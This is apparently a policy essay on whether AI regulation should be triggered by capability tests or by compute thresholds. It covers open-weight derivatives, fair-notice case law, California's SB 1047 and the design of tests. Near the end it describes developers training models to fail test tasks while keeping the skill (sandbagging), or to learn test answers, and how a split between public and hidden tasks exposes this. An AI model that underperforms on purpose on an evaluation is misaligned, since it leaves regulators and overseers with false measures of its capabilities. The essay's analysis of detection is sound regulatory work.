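Random checks can show that a screen is failing badly, but they are a poor way to find a few dangerous models. Suppose the regulator also gives a light test to 200 of the 7,800 models discarded in the third step, at a cost of $800,000. If 14 of the 7,800 are dangerous, the chance that the sample includes at least one is about 30%. If the light test catches 60% of dangerous models, as in the table, the chance of flagging at least one is about 19%.

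The funnel also starts from files on one site, so it leaves out private derivatives and those that circulate elsewhere. It doesn't cover scaffolds either. If the five-person team published its agent program separately, a harmless-looking derivative could pass the light test in the regulator's plain scaffold and become dangerous in the team's better one. The regulator could reduce this risk by retesting the base models whenever a much better public scaffold appears, which would take ten tests instead of a thousand.

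A public reporting channel would catch some derivatives that the funnel misses. Outside researchers and users will notice a surprisingly capable derivative sooner than a yearly review would reveal it. In Europe, they could report it to the scientific panel, which can send the Commission a qualified alert.

### Duties after release

Suppose one of the six is the derivative that the team posted under a pseudonym. By the time of the deep test, people have downloaded it 40,000 times, and nobody answers messages to the account. The regulator can designate the weights, but it can't find the people on whom the designation imposes duties.

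Withdrawing an open-weight model wouldn't remove the copies people had already made. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reports that people discovered only after the release of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, that it could produce child sexual abuse material. Its distributors eventually withdrew the model, but copies stayed in circulation. According to AISI, the developer of a closed language model can watch for misuse, improve its safeguards, cut off users or withdraw the model, but publishing the weights permanently ends all of these options.

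Even a large company can release a model anonymously for a while. Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 Flash on public services as "Ox Alpha", and the model became popular before the company confirmed that it was the developer. Z.ai had a commercial reason to identify itself, but someone who modifies a model and gives the derivative away may have no such reason.

The duties would therefore have to fall on whoever still has some control, such as the platform that hosts a copy of the model. The platform could remove that copy or restrict access to it, preserve the upload records and look for near-duplicates. These steps would stop casual users but do little to stop determined ones.

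Companies that run the derivative for customers can monitor its use, retest it and switch it off, so most of an ordinary provider's duties make sense for them. They may also account for much of the use of large derivatives, because these need far more memory than an ordinary home graphics card has. GLM-5.3 Flash, for example, has 320 billion parameters, which take up about 160 gigabytes even at four bits each. Someone who rents chips from a cloud provider can still run such a model privately, and the provider may not know which model it is.

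The base developer keeps the least control, as Z.ai acknowledged before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3. Regulators could still require the base developer to follow reports about derivatives, warn the public and account for what it learns in its next release. DeepSeek's policy already includes some of this. The company says it will monitor public reports and research on its released models and accept problem reports through a published contact.

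When an anonymous derivative causes harm, it would be fairer to judge the base developer on the quality of its tests before release, including whether it tried the fine-tuning and scaffolds available then, than to hold it strictly liable. The case for strict liability is that the base developer made the harm possible, can be found, and usually has more money than the modifier. Strict liability would also push developers to think harder before publishing. But it would punish even a developer that tested carefully if the modifier used a method nobody knew about at the time. Many developers would also stop publishing weights, which would hurt the researchers and companies that benefit from them.

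Governments would have to handle much of the remaining risk by preparing for it. AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to use the best closed models to fix weaknesses, before similar skills become available without safeguards. This works tolerably well for hacking, because defenders can patch known vulnerabilities, but there is no obvious fix for a freely available model that is good at AI research. A test for that skill could reliably keep the model out of circulation only if it came before the base developer published the model.

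## Whether a test-based trigger gives fair notice

Suppose a regulator finds the five-person team's derivative, tests it and designates it. Premise 5 is that regulators can do this fairly. The team can object that, before starting work, it could not have read or calculated anything that showed its model would come under the law. Courts in Europe and the United States have long heard such complaints, and they require less certainty than a FLOP count gives.

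### What courts require

In September 2005, security staff at Vienna airport stopped Gottfried Heinrich because he had tennis rackets in his cabin baggage. He boarded with them anyway, and staff ordered him off the plane. An EU regulation banned certain articles from aircraft cabins, but the list was in an annex that the EU had never published. In *Heinrich* (2009), the Court of Justice held that the annex could not impose obligations on individuals. The court reasoned that, under the principle of legal certainty, people must be able to find out exactly what their obligations are.

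The court is more tolerant of loose wording in a law that everyone can read. In *Intertanko* (2008), shipping organisations challenged a directive that required states to punish pollution caused by "serious negligence" without defining the term. The court upheld the directive because every member state's law already used the concept. Providers have no such legal history to consult for "high impact capabilities".

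The American counterpart is the vagueness doctrine, which courts derive from the constitutional guarantee of due process. The leading case, *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), concerned an Oklahoma law that required state contractors to pay at least the "current rate" of wages in the "locality", with criminal penalties for paying less. Employers paid various rates, and it was unclear how far a locality extended. The Supreme Court struck the law down because people of ordinary intelligence would have to guess what it meant.

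The Court later relaxed the vagueness test for business regulation. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), it reasoned that companies can read the law before they act and can often ask the authorities what it means. The Court also accepts more vagueness when the penalties are civil and less when a law threatens free speech. A team that publishes its model's weights might argue that a test-based trigger threatens its speech.

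A capability trigger with civil penalties, a published method and an office that answers questions would have a good chance of surviving a fair-notice challenge in an American court. The AI Act's automatic route is harder to defend, because it has no list of benchmarks and no passing score.

### Deciding before or after the fact

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when they get their content. A rule has its content before people act, while a standard gets much of its content afterwards, when an official or a court applies it. For example, a ban on selling milk more than ten days old is a rule, and a ban on selling milk unfit to drink is a standard.

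A rule costs more to write than a standard because someone has to work out the details in advance, but it costs less to follow because the people it might affect don't have to predict how an official will apply it. Kaplow's analysis therefore favours rules for situations that come up often and standards for rare ones. Suppose a published set of tasks costs $620,000 to write and time, as in the earlier budget, and lets each developer check its model for $4,000. Under a standard, each developer might instead pay lawyers and testers $20,000 to guess what the regulator will decide. The rule saves each developer $16,000, so the total savings exceed the $620,000 once 39 developers have used it.

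Deciding afterwards lets the regulator take account of training methods that nobody knew about when the law passed, and a developer can't design a model to stay just under a line that hasn't been set. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that Sean Cairncross, the US National Cyber Director, said an AI regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it got through the process. He was arguing against regulation in general, but his objection applies more to detailed rules than to standards.

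The main drawback is that the designation comes too late to influence the developer. Kaplow points out that people are more likely to comply with a law when they can easily learn what it requires. A team that learned in advance that its model would cross the threshold might keep the weights private, but a designation made after the weights are published can't undo the release.

A capability trigger can be a rule rather than a standard, and a compute threshold is not always a rule. In *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (2012) separates a law's complexity from the question of when its content is decided. A trigger that fixes 50 tasks, a scaffold, a token budget and a pass mark in advance is complicated, but it is still a rule. The European Commission's power to weigh the criteria in Annex XIII is much closer to a standard.

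### The performance clause in SB 1047

In 2024, California legislators tried to add a performance criterion to a compute threshold. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers of "covered models" to guard against catastrophic harm. The April text (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024) covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model whose training compute was "sufficiently large that it could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" than a model trained with that much compute in 2024, "as assessed using benchmarks commonly used to quantify the general performance" of leading models.

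This was only a partial capability trigger, because it was still based on the performance one could expect from a given amount of training compute. As training methods improved, the compute needed for 2024's performance would fall. If it fell threefold a year, which is within the range Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite, the threshold would drop from 10^26 FLOP in 2024 to 1.1 × 10^25 in 2026 and 3.7 × 10^24 in 2027. A new base model trained in 2027 with 6 × 10^24 FLOP would then be covered.

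The five-person team would still have been exempt from the main duties, which applied only to models that weren't derivatives. The bill counted modified copies of a model, and models combined with other software, as derivatives. The clause would have kept the threshold up to date, but it would not have covered cheap improvements made after the original training.

A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected early on that there was "little to no certainty" about what the clause meant in practice. In *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, Senate Judiciary Committee staff largely agreed that the definition lacked clarity and asked who would decide which benchmarks were "commonly used". Oklahoma's "current rate" had a similar problem. Wiener promised to work on the definition.

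The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, and in June Wiener removed the clause instead of clarifying it. He replaced it with a second condition on the compute threshold, requiring that the training compute also cost more than $100 million. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* attributes the change to concerns that the clause would eventually catch smaller models. Transformer's *Wiener* quotes him as saying, "We’re not looking to cover startups." The reasons given in June were mainly about who would have to comply, although a better definition would also have addressed the complaint about vagueness.

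thezvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a commentary by a supporter of the bill, regretted the change because the old definition grew stricter over time and the new one would grow looser as chips got cheaper. It cites rough estimates that 10^26 operations cost $70 million, or $110 million on older A100 chips. At the lower price, a developer could use about 1.4 × 10^26 operations before reaching $100 million.

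The new definition also gave less certainty than a plain FLOP count. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) explains that developers would have estimated the cost themselves, using average market prices for cloud computing when training began. R Street Institute's later *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* argued that this left uncertainty about which models the bill covered.

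In August, THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) still included an objection to "undefined benchmarks", two months after Wiener had removed them from the bill. The same month, the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) criticised the bill for relying on compute and cost "rather than capability". The two complaints are compatible, since a critic could want a precisely defined capability test. But the Chamber proposed no such test, and it wrote that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair the bill.

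Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) described a choice between a threshold based on cost and computation and an evaluation of a system's "actual risks". He warned that smaller, specialised models might be at least as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, and that regulating only the largest could give the public a false sense of security.

This sounds like an argument for a capability trigger, and Newsom did ask for rules informed by evidence about AI capabilities, though he didn't name a test or say who should run it. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, which can't be determined by testing the model's skill. Senator Wiener's office complained in reply that Newsom had criticised the bill both for doing too little and for going too far.

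A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the compute threshold. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), legislators had narrowed the bill in response to opposition, partly by leaving out foundation models below the threshold. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust one of the bill's definitions. California therefore has the more predictable kind of threshold, but no way to regulate the small, specialised models mentioned in the veto message.

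### Not knowing before training

The most serious complaint about capability triggers is that a developer can't know its legal status before it trains the model. This is mostly true. Compute thresholds give better notice, but their advantage is smaller than it looks. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most estimates count only the final pre-training run, whereas the AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. A developer that used 9 × 10^24 FLOP for the final run and another 1.5 × 10^24 for fine-tuning and synthetic data would be below the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP if only the final run counted, but above it when all three are included.

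Still, a developer can settle that question by reading the definition and checking its own records. It can't predict a test result that way, so it is best for duties to begin only when the regulator designates the model. The developer then can't break the law by failing to predict a score. But it also has no duty under this trigger to protect the weights during training, which is one of the main reasons Heim and Koessler prefer a compute trigger.

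A safe harbour, which protects people who meet stated conditions from penalties even if they turn out to be wrong, can deal with part of this. SB 1047's April text had one for developers that decided before training that their model qualified for an exemption. If the decision was an honest mistake, the developer stayed in compliance by reporting it within 30 days of finishing training and switching the model off until it met the other requirements. A law with a capability trigger could likewise excuse developers who made a reasonable forecast and reported a surprising result, while requiring basic security for any training run meant to improve a model's autonomy or its ability to do AI research.

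A grace period after designation would make most sense for paperwork, since it would give the team time to hire an evaluator and write a risk plan. But if the team hasn't released the model yet, the regulator would want any duty to secure the weights to begin at once, because the team could publish them during even a month's delay.

### The tester's choices and changing tests

A developer might accept a test and still object to how the regulator runs it. AISI's hacking tests suggest that a regulator could often decide the result by choosing the token budget after seeing the model.

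Publishing the protocol removes most of that discretion. The protocol would fix the scaffold, the token budget, the number of attempts and the treatment of cheating, and the regulator would have to use it for every model. This makes the results fairer but not necessarily more accurate, because a fixed scaffold may suit some models better than others. The regulator could allow a better scaffold if it published the change first and gave every developer the new scaffold.

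A test result could also create a rebuttable presumption, as the 10^25 line does in Europe. A model that scored above the test's threshold would fall in the class unless the developer showed the score was misleading, perhaps because the model had found the answers in its test environment. A presumption suits a noisy measurement, but the right to rebut it is of little use if doing so takes a $300,000 deep test. The regulator should have to give the developer the full records of each run, and repeat the test at its own expense if the developer points to a plausible error.

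A test-based trigger works best if the regulator hears from the developer before it decides. Otherwise, a scoring error could stand for at least six months, because Article 52 doesn't allow a reassessment sooner. Giving the developer two weeks to comment on a draft decision would prevent many such errors. If the model were already spreading, the regulator could impose temporary measures while it waited for the reply.

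Tests also change. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the US communications regulator had begun to treat a single swear word on air as indecent, then applied this stricter policy to programmes broadcast before the change. The Supreme Court set the decisions aside because the broadcasters lacked fair notice. A new AI test could unintentionally have the same effect. METR's larger task set raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55%. An equal percentage increase would move an unchanged model from 6 hours to 9.3, over the eight-hour line.

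The regulator should therefore announce a new test before using it and let models that passed the old one keep their status for a fixed period. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose an update every six months, which would leave little time between announcements. Compute thresholds can also change. The Commission can change the European figure, and a later version of California's SB 1047 would have required yearly regulations updating the definition of a covered model. But a developer can quickly check its records against a new FLOP figure, whereas a new test requires running the model again.

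### When a stranger builds a better scaffold

A model can also cross the threshold because of someone else's work. Suppose the team's derivative scores six hours at release, and a stranger then publishes a scaffold that raises the score to ten. The regulator now has good reason to designate the model, even though the team hasn't changed its weights.

The California Chamber of Commerce compared this kind of responsibility to making an engine designer guarantee that nobody will build a dangerous car around the engine. The April text of SB 1047 partly imposed such a responsibility, because it counted a dangerous capability even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned or modified the model to demonstrate it. Testing a model this way is reasonable before release, when the developer can still act on the result, but it is a poor basis for punishing a developer over a scaffold that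 didn't exist at the time.

Under the fair approach, the regulator would judge the original release by the scaffolds and training methods that were public then, so the team would have no duties for the period before the new designation. From that date, it would have duties only over what it still controls, such as the version it runs for customers.

A new scaffold doesn't change whether a model meets a compute threshold, but fine-tuning can still create the same unfairness. Under the amended SB 1047, the original developer of a covered model stayed responsible for fine-tuned versions until someone used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune them. The Assembly committee doubted that any developer could guarantee the safety of so many possible changes. It noted that OpenAI's models began to change their behaviour after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. GPT-4's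 training reportedly used 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many, though the committee warned that the 13 trillion figure came from a leak and might be wrong.

### Modifiers who can't afford advice

Compute thresholds are easiest on small modifiers, who can quickly tell that they are far below the threshold. A capability trigger could make thousands of them worry about being covered when only a few are. If a lawyer charged $600 an hour and needed 20 hours to advise the five-person team, the bill would be $12,000, more than a quarter of what the team spent on fine-tuning.

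SB 1047 included a "limited duty exemption" meant to protect harmless models. A developer could claim it for a model that would perform worse on all the relevant benchmarks than a model that clearly lacked dangerous capabilities, and would be no more capable in general. thezvi thought this dealt well with false alarms, because the developer of an unremarkable model only had to point this out. But the exemption depended on the same undefined benchmarks as the performance clause. A developer claiming it before training also had to predict the results and certify the basis for its claim under penalty of perjury. A small company might well hire a lawyer before signing, though a large one can manage these requirements.

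Modifiers should be able to use a safe harbour without having to predict their model's test results or hire a lawyer. The regulator could publish a list of base models that deep tests have placed well below the threshold. Anyone who fine-tuned a listed model and posted a short description of the training would have no duties until the regulator contacted them. Like any cheap screen, this would miss some dangerous derivatives, but the regulator could still designate them later. The regulator would also get thousands of training descriptions, which it needs to choose which models to test.

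Teams working from stronger base models could ask for a ruling before release, as the June 2026 order already lets American developers do. A ruling would be more useful to a small team if the regulator ran the light test for free and were bound by the result for the version it tested. The team would then have a written answer before it uploaded the weights, which would serve most of the purpose of fair notice. A thousand rulings a year would cost about $4 million at the prices given earlier.

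### Published tests and classified ones

A published test lets developers check their models in advance, but it also lets them train for the result they want. A company that wants an impressive score might train on the answers, so that a harmless model crosses the threshold. A modifier who wants to avoid designation might train the model to fail the test's tasks while keeping the underlying skill. Within a year, the score might reflect the developer's motives more than the model's capabilities.

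A classified test is much harder to train against, but it doesn't give developers fair notice. Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the threshold in the American order, and that the public won't get to comment on the criteria as it usually does with federal standards. Foreign developers may also hesitate to hand a model to an American intelligence agency. The Straits Times reported in August that even the framework around the tests might stay private. A developer whose model meets the threshold can't tell whether the tasks were sensible or the scoring was correct.

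The vagueness doctrine poses little threat to the order while it remains voluntary, because a developer that declines to take part breaks no law. A binding version would be more open to legal challenge. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court held that a Chinese-owned company should have received notice, access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer it when a presidential order forced it to sell its wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. The court didn't require the government to reveal classified material. In Europe, it would be very hard under *Heinrich* to bind anyone with a secret threshold.

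Neither case requires a regulator to publish every question. Candidates for a medical licence know the syllabus and the pass mark without seeing the exam, and a capability test can work the same way. The regulator would publish the skills tested, the protocol, the cut-off and 50 practice tasks, and keep another 50 tasks of similar difficulty hidden for the official test.

Suppose the cut-off is half of the hidden tasks. If a developer estimates from practice runs that its model succeeds 40% of the time, the model has about a 10% chance of reaching the cut-off by luck. At 30%, the chance is about 1 in 400. These figures are rough because they assume that the hidden tasks are as hard as the practice ones and that success on one task doesn't affect the chance of success on another. But a developer could use them to decide whether to ask for a ruling, add safeguards or delay a release.

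Two sets of tasks also make cheating easier to detect. If a model solves 10 of the public practice tasks and 30 of the hidden ones, luck is very unlikely to explain the gap, and the regulator should suspect that someone trained the model to fail the practice tasks. If it solves 45 practice tasks and 20 hidden ones, it has probably learned the answers to the practice tasks.

The hidden tasks still need outside checks. An independent reviewer, bound by confidentiality, could examine them when a developer disputes a result, and the regulator could publish each set after retiring it. Replacing 50 tasks every year would cost about $620,000 at the earlier estimate, under 3% of the $24 million testing budget. The regulator would have to keep tasks classified if they would teach someone how to do harm, such as how to attack a power grid. For those tests, it could still publish the cut-off and let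 a cleared expert check the scoring for the developer.
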